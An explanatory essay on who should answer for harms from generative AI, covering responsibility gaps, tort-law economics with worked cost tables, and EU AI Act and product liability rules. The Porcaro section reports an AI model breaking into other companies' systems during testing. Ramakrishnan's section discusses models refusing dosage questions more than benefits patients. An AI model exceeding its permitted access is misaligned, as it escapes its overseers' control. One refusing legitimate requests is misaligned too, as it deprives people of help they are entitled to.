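In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's own automatic braking was also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

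Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how common the pattern is. In her counterexample, the Therac-25, newspapers blamed the computer. Those accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

A deployer of generative AI can create a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the system's failures, by adding a human reviewer. Suppose a pharmacy chain asks a pharmacist to approve 200 of its AI assistant's answers an hour, or one every 18 seconds. She will miss some errors, and the chain can then blame her for approving them. Reed and colleagues warn that reviewers in this position may come to approve whatever the AI suggests, and they expect the organisation to prevent this through training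 and better procedures.

Sometimes nobody takes the blame for a harm. Dan Davies, a writer and former investment bank analyst, introduced the term "accountability sink" in a 2024 book about bad decisions in large organisations. It means an arrangement that cuts a decision off from anyone who might take responsibility for it. A rule book or an AI system can be one. If the chain's chatbot refuses a refund and the staff can only reply that the system has decided, the customer has nobody to argue with. The complaint also never reaches the manager who chose the system, so the chain doesn't learn from it. That manager could still be held to account, but the accountability sink hides their responsibility.

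### Do responsibility gaps exist?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers deny that the gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and others want to do something about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, belong to the last group. They think that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the one in culpability:

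| Gap | What is missing | Example with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Every company took reasonable care, but the assistant still gave a dangerous dose |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | A doctor accepts a chatbot's diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A council rejects a benefit claim because of a private company's model, and officials cannot explain the result |
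| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers make the assistant faster and assume that someone else is checking the doses |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that culpability gaps are older than AI, since large bureaucracies and companies also produce them. The gaps matter because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. A remedy for one gap may not affect the others. Making the chain pay regardless of fault would compensate the father, but it wouldn't help a doctor explain a diagnosis. They therefore want "meaningful human control", which means designing the technology and the organisation around it to respond to human reasons and to suit the abilities of the people involved. They outline this approach and leave the details to later work.

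Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He thinks existing practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology, so he disagrees both with pessimists who would halt AI because of the gap and with optimists who hope to bridge it. Others go further and argue that AI harms have too many responsible people, not too few. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher welcomes some gaps. He argues that some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and that leaving them to a machine can spare people the burden of making them.

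Much of this dispute is about what a person must control to be responsible. Nobody controlled the exact answer the daughter received, but the laboratory controlled the model's release, and the chain decided to let it answer dosage questions. Matthias admits in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, though it may be the most important one for a victim.

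A real gap in blame remains when everyone took reasonable care and could not have expected that kind of harm. Such cases are probably much rarer than outputs that nobody predicted, and the victim can still be compensated. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but strict liability can require a company to pay even if it does not deserve blame. His emphasis has since changed. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that corporate power is as much a part of the problem as the difficulty of predicting harm.

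### Grading responsibility by intention

Hilbert, who teaches at the University of California, Davis, proposed a way to divide responsibility in an article published on 30 October 2026. He argues that an AI system's output always goes back to human intentions, because someone must choose a goal before a machine can learn. Other people add their own intentions later, in five layers:

| Layer | Who acts | In the pharmacy case |
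|---|---|---|
| Goal | Investors and the developer | The laboratory decides what its training will reward |
| Training | The developer | The laboratory selects the data and corrects bad answers |
| Deployment | The deployer | The chain allows dosage questions and sets the safeguards |
| Use | The user | The daughter asks about her father |
| Care after release | The deployer and the user | The chain looks for errors and corrects them, and the daughter heeds any signs that an answer is wrong |

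Hilbert would ask three questions about the party at each layer: whether the decision was its own, whether the decision caused the harm and the harm was foreseeable, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear. The more specific a party's intention about the output, the greater its responsibility. A user who asks a chatbot to write a libel intends that output, while the developer chose only the process that made many outputs possible. The developer's responsibility therefore depends on what it knew, or should have known, about the risks.

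Hilbert illustrates this with a die. The manufacturer of a fair die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. Suppose harm occurs only if the same number comes up five times in a row. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01% and suggests that a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the person rolling the die. His figure is correct for a specific number, such as five sixes. If any number counts, the first roll can be anything and the next four must match it, so the chance is (1/6)<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.08%. If a million people each roll the die five times, the manufacturer can expect harm in about 770 cases, without knowing which.

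The same reasoning applies to a developer that knows of a rare failure. Suppose the laboratory finds in testing that one dosage answer in 10,000 is dangerously high, and the assistant answers a million dosage questions a year. The laboratory can then expect about 100 dangerous answers a year. It did not intend the one that harmed the father, so judging it only by specific intention would be lenient. But it knew that some patients would probably receive such answers, which is worse than ordinary carelessness. Hilbert's proposal can account for this knowledge because he also asks whether the developer disclosed the risk and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. In this case, those questions matter more than how specific the intention was.

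Responsibility also depends on who was warned. If the laboratory told nobody, it should bear much of the responsibility. If it warned the chain, the chain's share should rise if it neither blocked dosage answers nor checked them against its leaflets. Warning the daughter would achieve less, because she could not tell whether her answer was the one in 10,000 without asking a pharmacist, and her father saw no warning at all. Hilbert's suggestion about the die is therefore too generous to manufacturers. A warning should shift responsibility only to someone who can act on it, and it should not excuse a developer that could easily have fixed the fault.

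Hilbert insists that small percentages can matter. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which he calculates is about 630,000 people. That figure is for users who may be unwell, not people ChatGPT has harmed.

The proposal changes the question from who controlled the output to who made the decisions behind it, more than it refutes Matthias. The new question is usually more useful to a court, and it is close to what courts already ask in negligence and product defect cases. Hilbert presents his framework as an explanation of existing law that needs no new legal categories. He has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, so he has a professional connection to the litigation he discusses.

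He also acknowledges four practical problems: responsibility is hard to divide among several companies, fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model, some harms emerge only after release, and courts work slowly. To address the problem of proof, he would have courts presume a defect in some cases unless the company showed otherwise. Dividing responsibility is harder. He says each party's share should reflect how far its intention shaped the harmful output, but he offers no way to measure this. One model he suggests is the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, which makes each polluter liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. In the pharmacy case, the laboratory and the chain would then have to prove how small their contributions were, and they have far more of the evidence than the father does.

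## Which way of sharing the cost would prevent most harm?

Hilbert divides responsibility according to what each party intended and knew. Economists who study accident law instead look at how a rule will change people's behavior. They want the rule that minimizes the total of the harm from accidents and the money spent preventing them. This approach can justify making a blameless company pay if doing so leads to fewer overdoses.

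### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known formula comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Under Hand's formula, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare the burden with the expected harm the precaution would prevent. A filter that prevents £500 of expected harm is worth buying for £300 but not for £600, even though it would spare some people an injury. The result therefore depends heavily on the monetary value the court puts on injuries.

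In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued for placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at least expense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) applies this idea to AI and adds that any party the law does not expose to liability will invest too little in safety.

The cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, varies with the type of harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than downstream firms could with their own overlapping safeguards. But the pharmacy chain has the leaflets, so it can check a dosage answer against them more cheaply than the laboratory can.

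Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguished how carefully people act from how much they act. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) credits his 1980 work with the basic results on strict liability and negligence. Even a careful driver adds a little risk with every mile. Under negligence law, courts examine how people drive but seldom whether the trip was worth making, so drivers have no legal reason to drive less. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, which gives them a reason to drive less as well as more carefully. For an AI company, the amount of activity includes how many dosage questions its assistant answers and whether it offers that service at all.

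### A worked example

Suppose the pharmacy assistant has a 1% chance each year of causing a £100,000 loss, so the expected harm is £1,000 a year. The developer can install a filter for £300 that cuts the chance by 0.5 percentage points, preventing £500 of expected harm. The deployer can check answers for £200, which cuts the chance by 0.3 points and prevents £300 of expected harm.

| Precautions | Spending | Remaining chance | Expected harm | Total cost |
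|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | 1% | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Check alone | £200 | 0.7% | £700 | £900 |
| Filter alone | £300 | 0.5% | £500 | £800 |
| Both | £500 | 0.2% | £200 | £700 |

Society does best with both. Whether it gets both depends on who pays for accidents, if each company considers only its own costs and the two make no deal with each other:

| Who bears the loss | Precautions taken | Total cost | Expected loss left with the victim |
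|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Neither | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| The developer | Filter | £800 | £0 |
| The deployer | Check | £900 | £0 |
| Developer and deployer, half each, regardless of fault | Neither | £1,000 | £0 |
| Each company, for harm that its own missing precaution would have prevented | Both | £700 | £200 |

The equal split looks fair and compensates the victim in full, but it prevents no harm because each party's precaution would cost it more than it saves. The developer would pay £300 for a filter that saves it £250, half of the £500 benefit. The deployer would pay £200 for a check that saves it £150.

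The fault-based rule in the last row prevents the most harm. A developer that leaves out the filter can expect to pay £500, and a deployer that skips the check can expect to pay £300, so both take care. However, the victim then bears the remaining £200 of expected harm, because nobody was careless. The court must also know what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. If it wrongly believes that the filter costs £600, it will excuse a developer that should have installed it.

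Bargaining can make some of the other rules work better. A developer that bears the whole loss gains £300 from the deployer's check, so it could offer the deployer £250 to carry it out. Both would be better off, and the total cost would fall to £700. The deal works only if the developer can tell whether the deployer does the check.

The amount of activity also matters in this example. Suppose the two companies earn a joint profit of £100 a year from the assistant after paying for both precautions. Under the fault-based rule, they keep the £100 while patients bear £200 of expected harm. Under strict liability, they would lose £100 a year and close the service. Closing it is right if nobody else benefits. But if users gain £300 a year more from the assistant than they pay for it, closing it destroys a service worth a net £200 a year to society. Much of the disagreement between supporters of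 strict liability and supporters of negligence is about how often AI resembles this second case.

### When the developer cannot pay

If the developer must bear the whole loss but has only £50,000 in assets, it cannot lose more than £50,000. The filter therefore saves it 0.5% of that amount, or £250. Because the filter costs £300, the developer does not buy it, although it would prevent £500 of expected harm. The total cost returns to £1,000, and a victim recovers at most half of the loss. This is the judgment-proof problem, in which a party that cannot pay a court's full award has too little reason to prevent the harm.

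Fault-based liability can have the same problem, depending on which accidents the careless developer must pay for. If the developer pays only for accidents that the filter would have stopped, its expected payment is again £250. If it pays for every accident that happens while the filter is missing, and the deployer does its checks, its expected payment is 0.7% of £50,000, or £350, so it buys the filter.

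*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem among start-ups that sell AI legal help. They can serve thousands of people at little cost, so a single systematic error may produce claims far larger than their assets. A catastrophe would put even a very large developer in the same position. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of the effect in environmental liability. It argues for compulsory insurance because a company that expects bankruptcy to wipe out its debts has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily.

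Another remedy is to let victims collect full damages from any responsible party that can pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, and accept that it might slow deployment. Because the proposal covers only careless parties, a company could avoid paying an insolvent partner's share by taking reasonable care itself.

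### The case for strict developer liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a tiger. He notes that the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous, so someone whose dynamite or tiger injures a neighbour must pay even after taking reasonable precautions, a rule called strict liability. A victim who has to prove negligence must usually identify something the developer should have done differently, which is hard when even the developers do not know how to make their models reliably safe. Strict liability spares victims this task and leaves the search for precautions to the companies that know most about the models.

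Ordinary damages would still not work for the worst risks. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, so that developers pay for some of it before a catastrophe happens.

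For example, suppose a certain kind of failure usually causes £1 million of harm, but one such failure in 100 would cause £10 billion. Each failure then carries about £100 million in expected catastrophic harm. A court hearing an ordinary £1 million case could add roughly that amount to the damages, which would give the developer a reason to fix the fault before a disaster. The weakness of this approach is that the court would have little past experience from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the right addition is £1 million.

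Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, makes a more modest proposal in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He wrote it shortly after an OpenAI model broke into other companies' systems during testing, which OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week. He argues that guardrails on models with hacking skills will always be imperfect, so a serious risk remains however careful everyone is. He therefore wants the law to treat testing or using these models as "ultrahazardous", another term for abnormally dangerous. Judges and juries would then not have to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

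Porcaro would make the company hosting the model and the model's user jointly and severally liable. This differs from making every developer liable, although OpenAI was the developer, host and user in the incident he describes. He admits that the doctrine traditionally covers risks of physical injury and property damage, while hacking mostly causes financial loss and data theft. State legislatures could extend it if courts would not.

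Developers may also become the cheapest cost avoiders more often as models improve. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that operators can do less to prevent harm as models act more independently, or as developers come to know much more about the models than operators do. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favors studying how a person and an AI system interacted, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when no evidence of the interaction survives.

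### The case for negligence

Strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, but developers receive only part of the benefit. This is the central objection to strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, finds that scholars who favour stricter rules considerably outnumber those who defend negligence.

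In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, which is very close to the pharmacy case, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse far more often than is good for patients. But if it pays only when answering was unjustified, its interests match society's. Similarly, a model that teaches programming well may help one student in thousands to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Ramakrishnan thinks hardly any court would make the developer pay just because the model's lessons made the theft possible.

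Shavell and Weil reply that strict liability should stay and the government should subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular answers. A well-subsidised developer would still save money by blocking any dosage question that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy for each useful answer could solve this in theory, but probably no government could run one.

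Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities. They would have to decide whether the ability to find weaknesses in simple software counts, or only the ability to find them in complex software, or only the ability to attack a power grid. Any sensible answer would depend on how much risk each ability creates and what justifies releasing it, which courts already consider under negligence law. American courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous goods, and an influential statement of American tort law excludes activities in common use. Porcaro's focus on hosts and users partly avoids the problem with sellers, but as capable models spread, it becomes harder to call their use uncommon.

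The most serious problem with negligence is that it is hard to prove. Ramakrishnan would ease this by letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care. With this change, negligence and strict liability would differ fairly little in practice for the most obvious failures. Product law has moved away from strict liability towards the same middle ground. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts adopted strict product liability partly because victims struggled to prove negligence, but they now usually expect someone who complains about a design to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

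Negligence is still less effective at limiting the amount of risky activity. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the harm its model still causes, even if the model answers a billion questions a day. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore more persuasive for medical advice, which helps many people, than for a risky internal test whose benefits go mainly to the company running it.

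### The case for making deployers pay

A deployer chooses the task, sees the setting and can often check the result. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a developer's model and carelessly trains it to diagnose rare diseases. The university should answer for a wrong diagnosis, and the developer should do so only if it had reason to expect carelessness. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) likewise holds the operator of an automated car park responsible if someone gets in with a fake number plate. The article proposes making developers and deployers jointly liable for other risks, such as users feeding a system biased data, and barring developers from using contracts to shift this responsibility to others.

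Some people in the industry go much further. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. In the worked example, that rule leads to the check but not the filter.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) examines the choice with a mathematical model of a professional, such as a doctor or an architect, who uses an AI system's advice. The advice is reliable with probability *p*. When it is unreliable, it is right half the time by luck, so the overall chance of a correct answer is (1 + *p*)/2. With *p* at 0.9, that is 95%. The professional can pay to check for errors but will miss some. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but the professional cannot see whether it has done so.

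If the professional is liable, he has the right incentives to check the AI's advice and decide when to use it. But the developer then has no reason to spend on accuracy, because nobody can see the improvement and pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional may check less. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only when his checking is essential and liability makes him do it. Once the technology is accurate enough to need no checking, the developer should be liable, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

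They also study a combined rule, under which the professional is liable unless he checked, in which case the developer pays. This rule further weakens the case for ordinary deployer liability, but it requires a court to be able to find out whether the professional checked. Better technology can also do harm in their model, because professionals may stop checking a more accurate system while checks are still worthwhile.

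### Does it matter which company pays first?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The avoidable cost of accidents is *b*/*N*<sup>β</sup>, where *N* is the effective amount of safety training data and β measures how quickly the cost falls as data increases. If β is 0.5, halving this cost takes four times as much data. Tsoy first assumes that only the firms pay for accidents. The developer still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit.

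Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. If the law only transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety investment and profits do not change. This happens because the companies negotiate over the firms' safety spending as well as the price, and because nobody goes bankrupt. De Chiara and colleagues get a different result because their professional cannot see what the developer has spent. Who pays first therefore matters most when customers cannot judge a model's safety or one of the companies cannot pay.

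In Tsoy's model, new liability encourages investment in safety by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. Investment depends on the product of the avoidable accident cost and the room for profit. Suppose new liability raises the avoidable accident cost by half. If the room for profit falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the product rises by 47%, so investment rises too. If the room for profit falls to 0.30, the product drops by 10%. Liability for harm that nobody can prevent is therefore the kind most likely to reduce spending on safety.

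Rules that apply only to deployers may also make developers less careful. Fast Company Middle East compares this with food suppliers who take less care because they know every restaurant must inspect its ingredients. Laufer and colleagues found in an earlier model that weak safety rules could backfire in this way. Tsoy found no such effect in a model that included competition and treated safety costs differently, so the danger depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on real AI companies. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophes and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

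Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helps to fund, would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The worked example supports this only if dividing responsibility means giving each company its own duty to take care. Splitting the cost of every harm by percentage, regardless of fault, can leave each company with too little reason to prevent it.

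### Caps, safe harbours and open models

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, and a cap limits how much it can owe. Supporters say both let companies plan and innovate without fearing a ruinous lawsuit.

A cap on liability has the same effect on incentives as a shortage of money. If liability were limited to £50,000, even a rich developer would leave out the filter in the worked example. Nuclear power law nevertheless combines a cap with compulsory insurance and strict liability for a single party. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for catastrophic AI accidents, with the developer liable. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, and the insurer then has a reason to demand precautions. This might prevent more harm than unlimited liability that nobody could pay, but the cap would have to be high.

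How well a safe harbour works depends on its conditions. If it requires the filter, it works like a clear negligence rule, and nobody has to argue about what reasonable care means. But if it requires only a £50 warning that nobody reads, the developer will pay for the warning and skip the filter. The conditions also need regular revision, because this year's best precaution may be inadequate next year.

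A US Senate bill would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities laws, unless the providers took reasonable steps to prevent it. That exception makes the bill closer to negligence than to strict liability. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes the bill, arguing that it targets wealthy companies and conflicts with the usual economic tests for when a producer should pay. This argument would be stronger against a rule without the exception.

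Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest case. Ramakrishnan explains that the developer cannot monitor such a model after release or correct faults it discovers later, and that malicious users can easily remove its safeguards. But open release also lets independent researchers study how a model works and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. A developer that gives its model away has no access fee to raise, so it cannot pass the cost of liability to its users as Tsoy's developer does. Strict liability might therefore end open release even where its benefits outweigh the harm. A negligence rule would let a court weigh the benefits against the harm, and the developer would still have to justify releasing a model with dangerous abilities.

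Developers can also release a model in stages, giving defenders access first. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this choice for AI that is useful to both attackers and defenders. In the model, full liability is best if the defenders' head start is long enough. If people lose a lot while waiting for wider access, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. This argument for limiting liability is more precise than a general appeal to innovation because it depends on how much people lose by waiting.

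### Evidence from other industries

Some of the best evidence on how liability affects innovation comes from medical devices, and it is mixed. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared American states that limited doctors' liability with states that did not. The limits were associated with fewer new device patents, probably because doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment.

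Galasso and Luo found the opposite in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, lawsuits over implants suddenly raised the risk for companies that supplied the plastics in them. Patents for new implants then fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices, although the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. The suppliers earned little from implants and could stop selling to implant makers. A large AI developer earns much more from its business customers, so it is less likely to stop serving them all, but it might refuse to serve a small, risky field such as paediatric medicine.

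Vaccines show how a limit on liability can keep a useful product available. Ramakrishnan cites research by Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines appeared after Congress protected manufacturers from lawsuits. Congress also created a programme that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. Vaccines would not be a precedent for an AI safe harbour that offered victims no such alternative.

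There is less evidence on safety. Ramakrishnan reports that several studies found lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay. That favours negligence, since a trial about carelessness reveals more about a company's conduct than a trial about whether its product caused an injury. But fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating dangers, because an investigation creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use. Ramakrishnan calls this perverse, because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and concludes that regulators or independent experts must check that they do.

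## What do European rules make developers and deployers answer for?

The European Union has separate laws for preventing harm and compensating for it. The AI Act gives companies duties, and public authorities can fine those that neglect them. The fines go into public budgets, not to injured patients. The Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate a patient, whether or not anyone broke the AI Act. In Bovens's terms, the forum is a regulator under the AI Act and a court under the directive.

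### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists tasks that usually make a system high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an independent safety check under certain older laws, such as the law on medical devices. Most chatbots fit neither description, so their providers mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

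Whether a health chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker sells it for. A chatbot that offers general tips on sleep probably does not count, but one that advises patients about their own medicines probably does, and software of that kind usually needs an independent check.

The provider of a high-risk system must look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life. It must also use suitable data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and report serious incidents. A deployer has lighter duties, but it must still follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it appears dangerous. Public bodies, and banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness, must also consider the effect on people's fundamental rights before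 they start using the system.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of these things:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for general-purpose AI. Under the Act, a hospital that uses an ordinary office chatbot to rank emergency patients becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider is no longer responsible for that system.

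The hospital then needs information that only the original provider has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists what that provider must share: technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the provider doesn't have to share any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the hospital with a provider's duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them.

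Companies that knowingly supply a high-risk system face stricter rules. They must agree in writing with its provider on what information and access they will give. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but not suppliers of open general-purpose models.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice describes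 one way to meet these duties.

### Who can impose a fine, and from when

The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for neglecting their duties during the first year those duties applied. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that about three weeks later the Commission sent several companies questions about their safety practices. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to press reports he cited.

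The Commission can fine a model developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same figures apply to breaches of the high-risk duties, but for a small firm the limit is the lower of the two. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore owe at most €60,000 for such a breach. One badly injured patient might win more than that in court, so liability may give small firms a stronger incentive to take care than fines do.

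Which authority supervises a chatbot depends on who built the model behind it. If the same corporate group makes the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both. If a small firm builds its chatbot on someone else's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the chatbot. In that case, the two regulators might need to share information to investigate a single wrong answer.

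The omnibus delayed most high-risk duties because the technical standards companies needed were late and some countries had not yet set up authorities. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that the omnibus did not suspend duties that already applied.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two bans added |
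| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the tasks in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

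Companies can also keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if it was on the market before the relevant date and its design does not change significantly. Makers of generative AI revise their products often, so many may not benefit from this exemption for long.

The two added bans cover AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules if it supplies a system intended to make such material, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only if it uses a system in order to make such material.

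### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 product liability law. It applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. Some guides say "after 9 December" because of an error in the original text, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

Under the old law, lawyers disputed whether software was a product, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a guide for small Austrian firms. The new definition of a product includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Software that customers use online also counts, according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The directive also covers a free chatbot if a company supplies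 it in the course of business.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer shares a model as a hobby and a company builds it into a paid health chatbot, the volunteer is exempt and the company is liable for the whole product, including faults in the model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services. According to the IAPP chart, supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial, even if the software is free.

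A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. At least four countries were ready by early December, and others may have been, since Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to finish in the autumn. Austria had a draft but, as Januschewsky reported on 4 December, no government bill. Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

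The delay matters to victims because a directive does not directly bind private companies. Someone injured by a chatbot in a country that missed the deadline would have to sue under the old national law. Judges should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

### Whom an injured patient can sue

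Suppose a twelve-person firm in Munich launches a health chatbot in February 2027. It builds the chatbot on an American developer's general-purpose model, adding its own instructions and a collection of medicine leaflets. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the chatbot replies that she can. Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding, and a week later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

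Like the chain in the pharmacy case, the Munich firm counts as the provider of its chatbot under the AI Act and as a manufacturer under the directive. She can sue the firm whether the fault lies in the firm's own instructions or in the model, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components it has built into its product.

She can also sue the American developer if the model was defective and made the chatbot defective. The directive defines components to include intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work, which seems to describe a model that the chatbot uses over the internet. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault came from the chatbot's design or from the firm's instructions to it. So if the model usually warned about ibuprofen but the firm had told it to keep answers to one sentence, the developer would have a good defence.

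Because the developer is outside the EU, she may be able to sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe instead. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, but a court would have to decide whether that representative also counts as one under the directive.

If the firm and the developer are both liable, their liability is joint and several, so she can claim full compensation from the developer if the small firm goes bankrupt. The developer is liable only if the model was also defective. If only the firm was at fault and it has no money or insurance, she may get nothing. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims but does not require them to.

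Fine-tuning could change who counts as the manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and create or increase a danger.

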